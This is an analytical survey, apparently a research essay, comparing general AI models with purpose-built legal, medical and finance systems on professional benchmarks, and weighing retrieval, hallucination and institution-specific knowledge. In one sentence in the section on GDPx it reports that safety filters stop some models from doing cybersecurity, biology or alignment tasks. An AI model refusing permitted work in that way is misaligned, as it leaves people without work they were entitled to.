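| GPT-6 Astra, web and case-law search | Vals AI | 208 test | 39.4% |
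| Astra for Law, September, as restated in November | Not stated | Not stated | About 46% |
| Astra for Law, November, built on GPT-6.2 Astra | Vals AI | 208 test | 53.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, web and case-law search | Vals AI | 208 test | 55.8% |

In November, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reported that the September version had earned full credit on about 46% of questions, but did not explain why this differs from the 54% announced at launch. If the 46% comes from Vals AI's 208 test questions, the legal additions raised the score by about 7 points over plain GPT-6 Astra, less than half the gain the launch figures suggest.

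One possible reason is that Vals AI licenses the 200 validation questions to companies but keeps the test questions private. A developer who adjusts instructions while watching the score on one set will usually score a little lower on another. It is unclear whether OpenAI did this.

Vals AI ran plain GPT-6 Astra in a harness that includes CourtListener, a case-law database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The Free Law Project also supplies the case law in OpenAI's index. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% with this database, about the same as it had scored in OpenAI's test with web search alone. The comparison is rough because the questions and settings differed, but it suggests that the gains came from better searching, from statutes and regulations, or from the instructions, rather than from access to court opinions alone.

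By November, Astra for Law had a newer base model and an index a third larger, and it got 112 of the 208 test questions right. Five general models with Vals AI's ordinary tools had done slightly better. The best of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, got four more right, too small a lead to mean much. A law firm choosing on this test alone would have no reason to prefer the legal configuration to a leading general model that can search.

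### How retrieval goes wrong

Search can return the wrong material. It usually did in the medical system that Kim and Sohn's team checked, and retrieval made some answers worse. Harvey reports that it and a partner, Snorkel AI, collected case-law problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. Harvey chose the problems because models failed them, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

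More searching doesn't seem to help. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and got 15.5% of questions fully right, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls and got 42.9%. The stronger models spent more of their effort reading and checking sources.

A search can also return outdated law. An overruled opinion stays in the database, and nothing in its text shows that a later court has rejected it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated each case. Surprisingly, models did about as well on questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law (28.7% fully right) as on the test as a whole (27.2%). But where the law might change, the question gives a date for the answer, which may prompt a model to check in a way that a client's email usually won't.

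Models had more trouble when sources conflicted. On questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, 20.4% of their answers were fully correct, compared with 29.9% on the other questions, and every model showed this gap. In the departing sales manager's case, for example, a model could find the Delaware decisions on non-competes and the California statute that voids such agreements, summarize both correctly, and still give bad advice about which state's law applies.

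The failure that worries lawyers most is hallucination, when a model invents an authority or cites a real one for something it doesn't support. Vendors once presented retrieval as a cure. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) quotes Lexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The Stanford researchers tested commercial legal tools and found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries. A promise about links is fairly weak, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

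Later measurements vary widely, partly because they count different things. HAQQ (2026), which argues for adding citation-checking software to every model, reports that 24% of answers from ten models cited or applied law that didn't say what the model claimed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone graded the answers. In Vals AI's test, 4.3% of answers met all the lawyers' criteria but failed because of a bad citation.

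The lowest hallucination rate comes from LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal assignments that Harvey developed and Artificial Analysis runs. According to OpenAI, Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per assignment, or about four in total. Plain GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.59. Yet Astra for Law earned full credit on only 20.8% of the assignments, and so few hallucinations can't account for most of its failures.

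### Is the missing part knowledge?

If looking things up closed most of the gap between a model and a correct answer, domain knowledge would be something separate that a company could add when needed. The Astra for Law launch figures suggest that it closes some of the gap. GPT-6 Astra with web search failed 61.3% of the questions, and the legal additions reduced the number of failures by a quarter, to 46% of all the questions.

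The test is strict, though, which makes the remaining gap look larger. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are 9.4 on average. If a model met each criterion independently, it would need a success rate of about 90% per criterion to get 38.7% of answers fully right, and about 94% to get 54%. Real criteria aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a small improvement on each criterion can produce a large one in the headline score.

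In Drozdov and colleagues' comparison, the measured benefit of tools depends heavily on how answers are scored. They tested all 13 models both with tools and in a single attempt from memory. On average, 27% of answers were fully right with tools and 5% without. For Claude Opus 4.8, tools turned a net 37% of its failures into complete answers. They also raised its share of the available points from 63% to 85%, which closed 61% of the gap to full marks. So retrieval supplied most of the missing content but usually didn't produce a complete answer.

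By the paper's figures, about 30 answers in 100 missed a central legal conclusion, and another 39 missed only lesser points, such as a particular statute or rule. Some of these omissions may have happened because the model never found the right document, rather than because it reasoned poorly. OpenAI's reported 24% increase in reference cases found doesn't show how often this still happens, because it comes without a baseline. If web search had found 50 of every 100 reference cases, Astra for Law would find 62, but if web search had found 80, Astra for Law would find nearly all of them.

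Each question in Vals AI's test comes with the lawyers' list of sources, about six on average. A decisive experiment would put those sources in the model's input. The model would then already have the law, so any remaining failures would be failures to use it.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which LAB-AA is based on, comes closer to that experiment because each assignment has its own fixed set of documents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 4.6% of assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra on 14.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra with the legal configuration on 16.2%. The newer base model therefore added 10 points, and the legal configuration added less than 2. Something other than access to documents was evidently holding the models back, and upgrading the general model helped more than adding the legal configuration. The configuration added more on LAB-AA, about 6 points.

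General capability may be what is missing. With the same search tools, scores on Vals AI's test questions rose from 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 55.8% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. But some of that improvement may come from legal training. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had targeted training for professional environments, and the company now has a team of researchers dedicated to law. The ranking also doesn't simply follow general capability. GPT-6 Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48.1%, though Sol used about five times as many tokens per question.

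The models also seem to lack a sense of which points matter. The lawyers' reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 and still failed three questions in five. An experienced lawyer may know from practice which points a colleague would insist on, and that knowledge could be tacit. But the comparison favors the lawyers because they wrote both the reference answers and the criteria, and another lawyer might omit something they considered essential. The published results include no scores for lawyers who took the test without seeing the criteria, so it isn't clear how many of the 46% a competent lawyer would have got right.

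## How much professional work depends on knowledge held by one institution?

Some professionals do better work in a place they know. The clearest evidence comes from heart surgeons who operate at several hospitals and financial analysts who change banks. Nobody has established how much professional work depends on this familiarity. AI models score low on tests that require them to find an organization's information themselves, but that information is in a folder, so low scores are better evidence of difficulty using files than of a lack of knowledge that only insiders have.

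### Surgeons at more than one hospital

A freelance heart surgeon may operate at two or three hospitals in the same period. Her training and talent are the same at each, so any difference in her results between hospitals must come from something else.

*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations she had recently done there, while operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. The abstract, quoted in Healthcare Economist (2009), concludes that surgeons' performance is "not fully portable". It also reports preliminary evidence that the reason is familiarity with a hospital's assets, which could include anything from equipment to nurses.

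A surgeon's high volume at one hospital could be a result of her good performance there rather than the cause, since the hospital's cardiologists may send her more patients if she does well. She might also take her riskiest patients to the hospital with the best intensive care unit, which would make her results there look worse unless the researchers fully adjusted for risk.

"No significant difference" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 extra operations at a hospital cut the death rate there by 1 percentage point and 100 extra operations elsewhere cut it by 0.5 points, each with a margin of error of 0.6. Only the first effect is significant, but the gap between the two effects is 0.5 points with a margin of about 0.85, so the two kinds of experience might be equally useful. Several other studies from the same decade found that a heart surgeon's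 volume had little effect on patients' outcomes, wherever the operations took place.

*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a later study, compared kinds of experience directly by following 71 heart and chest surgeons through more than 6,500 operations in the ten years after a breakthrough procedure was introduced. Experience with the procedure helped more than experience with related ones, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it. This may be because a surgeon works out a new procedure with a particular team, who then know what she will ask for next.

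### Analysts who change banks

Security analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) examines what happens to star analysts who switch employers. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda describes the data as covering research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

| Kind of move | Change in the star's performance |
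|---|---|
| All moves together | Immediate decline, lasting at least five years |
| To a less capable firm, or without colleagues | The most pronounced decline |
| Between equally capable firms | Decline lasting two years |
| To a more capable firm | No significant decline |
| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

The specialized-expertise view predicts the overall decline, since the analysts kept their ability and their knowledge of the industry when they moved. But if the decline came only from not knowing the new workplace, analysts who joined stronger banks should have suffered too, because they were as new to their banks as those who joined weaker ones. So a good part of what a star loses by moving is probably resources, such as better data or a bigger sales force, which a stronger bank can replace. A move between equal banks holds resources roughly constant, so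 the two-year dip that follows is the closest measure here of how much performance suffers while an analyst learns a new workplace.

Selection is a serious problem for this study. An analyst becomes a star partly through luck, so her performance tends to fall afterward whether or not she moves. Some analysts also leave because they foresee trouble. Luck running out wouldn't by itself explain why performance held up better among analysts who moved with colleagues than among those who moved alone, but selection could. A bank that hires an entire team has presumably vetted its leader carefully, and strong banks can choose the stars whose records owe least to luck.

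In the study, a strong bank that hired a star from a weaker one, or hired the star's whole team, saw no significant loss. The advice in the headline of *Hiring away star performers from competitors?* (2008), a news report on the study, not to hire rivals' stars is therefore too broad.

### Tests that supply the context

A language model's only information about an employer comes from its input and the files it is allowed to open. Tests of professional work differ greatly in how much of this information they provide.

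OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is among the tests that give the model the most context. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and Towards AI's *TAI #172* puts the number of tasks at 1,320. Each comes with a prompt, some background and the files the model needs. One task asks for a document that a concierge team can use to enter club reservations consistently. Someone who knew the club's process had already written down the steps, which the model receives in one file, along with a file of screenshots.

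In *GDPval* (2025), people from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rank the model's as better, as good or worse. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when *GDPval* came out, with a win rate of 47.6%, which may include ties. Scores improved roughly linearly and more than doubled between GPT-4o in spring 2024 and GPT-5 in summer 2025.

General models given the local information were close to experienced professionals more than a year ago. The paper also reports that models did better when the researchers gave them more context, which suggests that the detailed prompts contributed to this result. The grading is rough, though, since the human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks, according to the business site Under30CEO.

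### Tests that make the model look for it

In three tests from 2026, the model has to find the information it needs. One of them, APEX-Agents, was released in January by Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts. To build it, Vidgen and colleagues had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out 33 projects, each lasting five to ten days. One team member played the client, and others took roles such as partner and associate. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, leaving an average of 166 files per project. In one of the simplest tasks, the model has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio using the share price implied by a valuation model in one file and the earnings per share in another.

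The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in June. Its 91 tasks are part of projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, including chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Claude Fable 5, which ranked first, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks.

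*GDPx* followed in November. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present it as a successor to GDPval, which they consider badly outdated because OpenAI designed its tasks before agents were widely used. GDPx covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance, but they deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Each task has a default limit of eight hours.

| Test | What the model gets | How an answer earns credit | Best score at release |
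|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, September 2025 | Prompt, background and the relevant files | Graders compare it with a professional's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | About 166 files per project | It meets every criterion | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| AA-Briefcase, June 2026 | Thousands of files | It meets every criterion | 3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| GDPx, November 2026 | A simulated workplace, with about 2,000 files in the finance example | Pass or fail in some fields, graded in others | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

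The last column doesn't show that models fail in proportion to how much they have to find, because the tests differ in too many other ways. For example, a GDPval score of 50% would mean doing as well as a professional, while 50% on APEX-Agents means finishing half the tasks.

The newer tests are also deliberately hard. Contributors to APEX-Agents could try draft tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. The two top-scoring models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not among these. This may be why the cheap Flash beat the larger Pro, and it is a reason to give that result little weight. Kan and colleagues likewise discuss how to write finance tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. Scores on such tests are a poor measure of how much of a profession's ordinary work a model could do.

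Scores on APEX-Agents have since risen. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* listed Qwen4 Max at 59.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 47.1%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 24.0%. Mercor also published the tasks with the scoring criteria and model answers, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Even so, the models' weakness at finding things in a project folder doesn't look permanent.

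### A buyout with 2,000 files

Kan and colleagues write that basically every model scored exactly 0 in law and finance on GDPx. Tamindir's Turkish news report, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, adds that all the models got zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Since each field carries equal weight, Claude Opus 5.5 must have averaged about 14.7% on the other nine to reach 12% overall, so the test is also hard outside law and finance.

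In the finance example that Under30CEO describes, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. With eight hours for the task, an associate who gave every file equal time would have about 14 seconds for each, so the first step is to decide which files to skip.

Suppose a partner at the fund asks how expensive the company is relative to its earnings. The figures in these steps are invented, except the price and the stake.

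1. The associate finds the signed purchase agreement, not one of the drafts. If 62% costs $880 million, all the shares are worth about $1,419 million.
2. A buyer of the whole business also takes on its debts. A bank statement shows $300 million of debt, which makes the total $1,719 million.
3. The latest accounts show annual earnings of $140 million. The price is therefore about 12.3 times earnings.
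4. An email from the company's finance director mentions that $15 million of those earnings came from selling a warehouse. The company won't sell that warehouse again, so the right figure is $125 million and the price is about 13.8 times earnings.

Anyone with a finance degree could do the arithmetic, and the rule about one-off gains is in the textbooks. The associate needs only a single sentence from an email within the institution, but she has to suspect that it exists. Nothing in the accounts indicates that information is missing, and a model that stops at step three will produce a well-presented memo with the wrong answer. According to the Decoder, the stronger models on AA-Briefcase tend to fail similarly. They meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources, whereas weaker models overlook whole files or produce something unusable.

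SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, got the test's tasks from 14 partners. Tamindir points out that these are start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. Such a company gains when a prominent test shows that models still have a lot to learn. It may also have sold similar tasks to one of the developers, giving that developer's model an advantage. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks the first time, which addresses sloppy tasks but neither of these problems.

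Safety filters also lowered some of the totals, because they sometimes stop a model from working on cybersecurity, biology or alignment tasks. If those three fields are excluded, GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first. The filters don't explain the zeros in law and finance.

### Why the scores are so low

A model can fail one of these tasks because it lacks a fact specific to the institution, because it makes a mistake somewhere in a long task, or because the scoring gives no credit for nearly correct work. The headline figures don't separate these causes.

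Requiring a model to meet every criterion magnifies small shortfalls, as on Vals AI's legal questions, and the effect grows with the number of criteria. If a task has 30 criteria and a model meets each one independently 95% of the time, it meets all of them in about 21% of attempts (0.95³⁰).

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 4 criteria | 10 criteria | 30 criteria | 150 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
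| 90% | 66% | 35% | 4% | Almost never |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% | 22% |

The last column is plausible. Turing, an AI company, has a private equity test that applies more than 150 checks to each task. Turing says each task would take a person over 20 hours, and it reports the average share of checks passed. With that many checks, nearly anyone would score close to zero if a task counted only when every check was passed.

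Whether strict scoring is fair depends on the criteria. In the buyout, a memo that gets 29 points right but the earnings wrong is useless to the partner, while one that leaves out one minor risk needs five minutes of editing.

Strict scoring can't be the main reason for the low scores on APEX-Agents, however. Those tasks have only about four criteria each, and the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of them on average, so it would have lost most of the marks even with partial credit. The assumption that criteria are independent is also badly wrong here. If it were right, an agent that met each of four criteria 39.5% of the time would give a complete answer about 2% of the time, but the actual figure was 24.0%. Agents tended to get a task mostly right or mostly wrong, which is what one would expect if meeting all the criteria depends on finding the right file or setting up the right calculation.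 On AA-Briefcase, no model got half the marks on 31 of the 91 tasks, but on the other 60, the rule that everything must be right may explain much of the gap between 3% and a respectable score.

Length matters because mistakes accumulate. An agent that makes an uncorrected error in 2% of ten-minute stretches would complete an hour's work without one 89% of the time, but eight hours' work only 38% of the time. Such errors should occur on some attempts and not others, and Vidgen and colleagues let each agent try every task eight times. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 23.0% of attempts and solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once. Its failures therefore consist of 17 percentage points from unreliability on tasks it sometimes solved and 60 points from tasks it never solved. Those 60 points need a different explanation, although the tasks weren't especially long. Experts who hadn't worked on them took an average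 of 1.37 hours per task to do a sample of 96 from scratch.

Those experts are also the best evidence on the role of local knowledge. Two-thirds of the APEX-Agents projects involve only fictional companies, so nobody could have worked at them or heard how they operate. The experts had the files and their professional training, and they could evidently do the work well enough to find flaws in a tenth of the tasks, though they were checking the tasks and not being scored against the models. If outsiders can do these jobs from the files, the models didn't fail because they lacked an insider's knowledge. They lacked some of what a professional brings to unfamiliar files, such as knowing that there is usually a later draft and that someone has usually explained an odd number in an email. This could be general capability or procedural knowledge of the records that deals and lawsuits leave behind.

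Models struggle even when they are given the document they need. *GDP.pdf*, another test based on professional work, includes the document with each question, and the best model on Surge AI's leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol, scores 35%. The low score is again partly by design, because *GDP.pdf* includes only questions that at least two frontier models failed in a way that mattered. Still, the result shows that a low score on professional documents need not come from difficulty searching an institution's files.

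SemiAnalysis could separate the causes by rerunning the buyout task with only the dozen relevant files. If scores rose sharply, the trouble was finding those files. If scores stayed near zero, SemiAnalysis could add a one-page briefing from someone who had worked on the deal and see whether they improved.

### What no file contains

Vidgen and colleagues state that each APEX-Agents project contains all the files its tasks require. In real organizations, this isn't guaranteed. The lawyer advising on the departing sales manager would need several things from her client, some harder to read than others.

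| What the lawyer needs to know | Where it is | Could a model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The signed contract and the bonus plan | Personnel files | Yes, with permission to open them |
| Whether the company has let other managers join rivals without suing | Old emails, and the memories of long-serving staff | Partly |
| Which director really decides about lawsuits | Probably nobody has written it down | By asking, if somebody will answer |
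| Whether the executive is bluffing about going to court | In his head | Only if he trusts it enough to say |

The first row, which includes the deferred bonus, probably matters most in this case. The second and third rows contain facts that people could state in a sentence but haven't, such as the short wire in the laser, and an assistant that asked good questions might collect many of them. The last row is different because the executive knows whether he is bluffing, but it is hard to get him to admit it.

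The share of work in the lower rows probably varies by profession. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers and found that they spent 47% of their time on core professional activities. The rest went to communication, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time. Some of that time is wasted, but new associates also use it to learn things such as which partner hates surprises. APEX-Agents based its tasks on the core activities.

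The amount of a firm's knowledge that is unwritten can also change. AA-Briefcase includes meeting transcripts, which few companies would have had a decade ago, and a firm that records its calls turns a lot of talk into files that a model can search. People may respond by keeping their frankest remarks for unrecorded conversations.

The evidence on surgeons and analysts suggests that some of this knowledge isn't held by any one person. An analyst who changes banks with her team keeps the colleagues who know how she works and whose work she knows how to use. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who have done 200 operations together may react to each other in ways neither could describe. A model that joins such a team is like a star analyst who changes banks alone. It can read the files faster than she could, but it still has to learn how the team works together. That took analysts about two years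 when they moved between equally good banks, and a model can only begin to learn it if the team keeps working with it and it remembers what happened before.

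## Where do purpose-built systems still win?

Purpose-built systems win mainly when they have something the general model in the comparison lacks, such as a private database, a set procedure or a lower price. These wins rarely show that the specialist system is better at the profession's core skill. Even in medical imaging, where general models have read difficult scans worse than radiologists do, models trained for medicine did worse than the best general ones on a 2026 test of 200 cases.

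To find out why a specialist system won, researchers can give the general model whatever it lacked and run the test again.

| Possible reason for the win | What to try | What it means if the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| The input is an image or a signal | Give the general model the findings in words | It couldn't see the problem but could handle the rest |
| Private data | Let both systems search the same documents | It lacked access |
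| A designed workflow | Put the general model in the same harness | It lacked a procedure that somebody had written down |
| Cost, speed or approval | Compare only the quality of the work | The buyer had reasons other than skill |

If the gap remains, the specialist system probably has some skill that general capability doesn't replace. Developers rarely run these checks, so it is often unclear why a specialist system won, as with OpenEvidence's win on questions from its own users.

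### Medical images

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists and general AI models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one correct diagnosis. They had to name the disease in a single line. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%. The best general model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. Microsoft's diagnosis test did not measure the ability to read scans, because it described every scan in words.

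The gap soon narrowed when the same team reran the test in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). The model scored 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs through the API. In one case of appendicitis, GPT-5 had failed to find the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel problem, while Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix and diagnosed the case correctly. The researchers had kept the cases private, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

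The claim about trainees is less reliable. In the original paper's breakdown, they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which works out to about 56% overall, not 45%. If the breakdown is right, Gemini 3 Pro had only matched them.

A second version of the test has 200 cases and penalizes overconfidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct diagnosis earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

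This scoring can give different scores to readers who know the same amount. Full marks are 10 points per case, so someone who gets 120 cases right and is confidently wrong about the other 80 scores 400, while someone who gets the same 120 right and declines the rest scores 1,200. Much of the radiologists' remaining lead may therefore come from recognizing which cases they can't judge reliably. The models trained for medicine were especially weak at this. They answered nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

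So medical training didn't help here, just as it didn't help MedGemma with photographs of wounds. But these medical models try to answer questions about any scan, while hospitals also buy programs that look for one thing, such as a fracture or a bleed. Those programs couldn't take a test where the answer could be any diagnosis, so RadLE leaves open whether the best of them still beat general models at their own task.

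Vendors' tests don't settle the question either. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares harrison.ai's radiology model with general ones, partly on the company's own test of 497 questions about 105 X-ray cases. Claude Opus 4.7 came last on the report's measure of findings and diagnoses, with 31.9%. The report suggests that Claude's answers may have strayed from the format radiologists use, so the score may understate what the model detected.

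*ABRA* (2026) gives better evidence about what general models lack. In its tasks, a model operates the software radiologists use to view scans. In one version the model receives the findings and only has to record them correctly, while in the other it has to find them in the images. Some tasks involve marking the findings, and others involve assigning a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. A perfect score is 1.

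| Model | Marking, findings supplied | Marking, from the images | BI-RADS, findings supplied | BI-RADS, from the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Most of these models could run the software and fill in the form, but they couldn't reliably identify what was on the scan. A hospital could use a purpose-built detector to find the abnormalities and a general model to do the rest. The general model would then use the detector as a tool, much as an accountant uses a calculator.

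In 2025, medical imaging was evidence against the general-capability view. That year's general models could draw on a great deal of written radiology but were still far less accurate than trainees at reading scans. Newer general models have closed most of that gap, which makes the view look better, although outsiders don't know how many labelled scans went into their training.

### Private data

Thomson Reuters had a better reason than most companies to build its own model, because it owns legal text that other developers can't freely use. It started with Qwen3.5, an open general model, and trained it further on about 200 billion tokens. According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, roughly a third of these were proprietary material such as case law, contracts and news, another third were synthetic examples of professional tasks, and the rest were general text. The company says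 it has used less than 10% of its content so far, and no customer data.

The resulting model, Thomson, came out in August 2026. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and that of the whole project at about $40 million. The model is first being used for Tabular Analysis, a feature that answers up to 100 questions about each of up to 10,000 documents. The company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, still uses other models for other tasks.

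Thomson Reuters (2026) claims that training on its content produces gains that access to the content alone does not. Its earlier comparison couldn't support this, because only its own model, Thomson, had access to Westlaw. For the launch, it also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 with access to the company's content. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) reports that Thomson narrowly beat both. On the open web, however, Thomson trailed both by about 15 points on how well its sources supported its claims.

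The domain-tuned model kept its lead after its rivals got the same documents, as the specialized-expertise view predicts. But Thomson had also been trained to use the company's own research tools, and part of its lead disappeared when it had to search elsewhere. That part may resemble the surgeons' advantage at a familiar hospital.

The lead also depends on which models are chosen for comparison. Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of models and gave them all the same tools in tests that involved tool use. The scores are out of 100.

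| Test | Qwen3.5 (the base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Legal deep research | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Tax deep research | 78.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Thomson on both research tests. GLM-5.2, an open general model from June 2026, came within half a point of Thomson's legal average. The extra training clearly improved on Qwen3.5, and Chen and colleagues say it closed a gap equal to as much as seven months of progress by the leading developers. That lead is useful but may last only about seven months.

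The biggest legal gain was 15 points on Harvey's benchmark. These scores evidently give partial credit, since the benchmark's strict pass rates are far lower. Each assignment in the benchmark comes with its own documents, so access to Westlaw can't explain the gain. The training seems to have improved how the model works through files, which is closer to procedural knowledge than to knowledge of the law.

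The company also had experts compare Thomson with five OpenAI and Anthropic models in more than 3,000 conversations, without telling them which system was which. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the others searched the web. The experts preferred Thomson on legal questions. In every pairing, they rated the two systems within 2.4 points of each other on legal soundness, but rated Thomson 5 to 10 points higher on completeness.

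Much of that preference probably came from the databases. When the researchers compared the full system with a version that had only the news tools, experts preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced one on 24%.

### Has anyone outside the company tested Thomson?

Thomson has had little outside testing. Vals AI ran it on a few benchmarks, including the legal research test on which general models had done well. Its weighted score on that test averaged 73.4% over three runs and rose to 78.6% when Thomson combined several attempts at each question. Claude Opus 4.8 earned about 85% of the available points in the earlier study of that benchmark, though the two scores may have been calculated differently.

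Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues (2025), a group mostly from Oxford with one author from Thomson Reuters, tested the smaller version of the model in *AnnoCaseLaw*, a paper since revised to cover newer models. They had law students mark the important passages in 471 American negligence decisions. Each AI model then had to pick out the same passages. The F1 score is high only if a model finds most of the marked passages without selecting many others.

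Small Thomson scored 58.5, compared with 64.6 for Gemma 4, a general model with a similar total number of parameters, and 65.3 for Claude Opus 5. SaulLM, an older legal model, scored 28.8. But Small Thomson beat the model it was built from by 7.3 points at finding the passages where a court applies the law to the facts. Franzone and colleagues don't credit this to legal training alone, because the model also trained on tax and journalism. Only one student marked each decision, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements.

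Thomson Reuters also published comments from academics who had early access. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, found that Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude all answered his tax students' harder questions correctly. He preferred Thomson's answers overall and liked their links to treatises.

Other owners of private data build models for similar reasons. Hospitals and medical-records companies can train models on millions of patient histories to predict events such as readmission. Banks and payment companies can train them on transactions to detect fraud, and trading firms can train them on market data.

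An advantage from private data may last as long as the owner refuses to share it. But it is weak evidence about expertise, because a brilliant lawyer without access to that data would have the same disadvantage.

### A designed consultation

Doctorina is a medical product that interviews patients by text and then suggests a diagnosis, tests and treatment. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), it runs on OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and smaller related models, all from 2025, rather than a model of its own. Its software assigns these models separate roles, such as questioning the patient and writing the final recommendation.

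The researchers tested it on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Another copy of o3 played the patient and revealed facts only when asked. Eight physicians and four newer general models interviewed the same simulated patients, and other physicians judged the results.

| Who ran the consultation | Correct main diagnosis | Choice of tests (0–100) | Initial treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
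| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The comparison with physicians is less interesting because their 57% is probably well below what they achieve in a clinic. Each worked through 30 cases in about six hours, typing questions and unable to look anything up. If a diagnosis on the list of acceptable alternatives also counts as correct, the physicians scored 85.0% and Doctorina 97.3%, which halves the gap.

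The result against general models is more surprising, because Doctorina ran on older models. The general models were told only to "Pretend you're a doctor and consult a patient." If a harness can make last year's models outperform this year's, a good procedure for questioning patients helps a lot. That would fit the Microsoft study, where weaker models gained the most from a harness.

But Doctorina's lead over the best general models is fragile. Its 3.3-point lead over Kimi K3 could easily be due to chance, and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher on tests and treatment. In a second run of Doctorina, its lead over Claude on diagnosis fell to 6.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Claude's treatment plans scored 8.3 points higher in that comparison, a statistically significant difference. The researchers had chosen the first run as the main one because it had fewer technical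 failures.

Six of the nine authors, including a co-founder, have ties to Doctorina. The judges could see which system had produced each answer. They assessed the general models separately from Doctorina and the physicians, more than two months after the original consultations. The researchers chose their main comparison after the original protocol, which had also called for a score based on each doctor's top three diagnoses. Doctorina may also have benefited from having o3 on both sides of the conversation, if a model is better at questioning a copy of itself.

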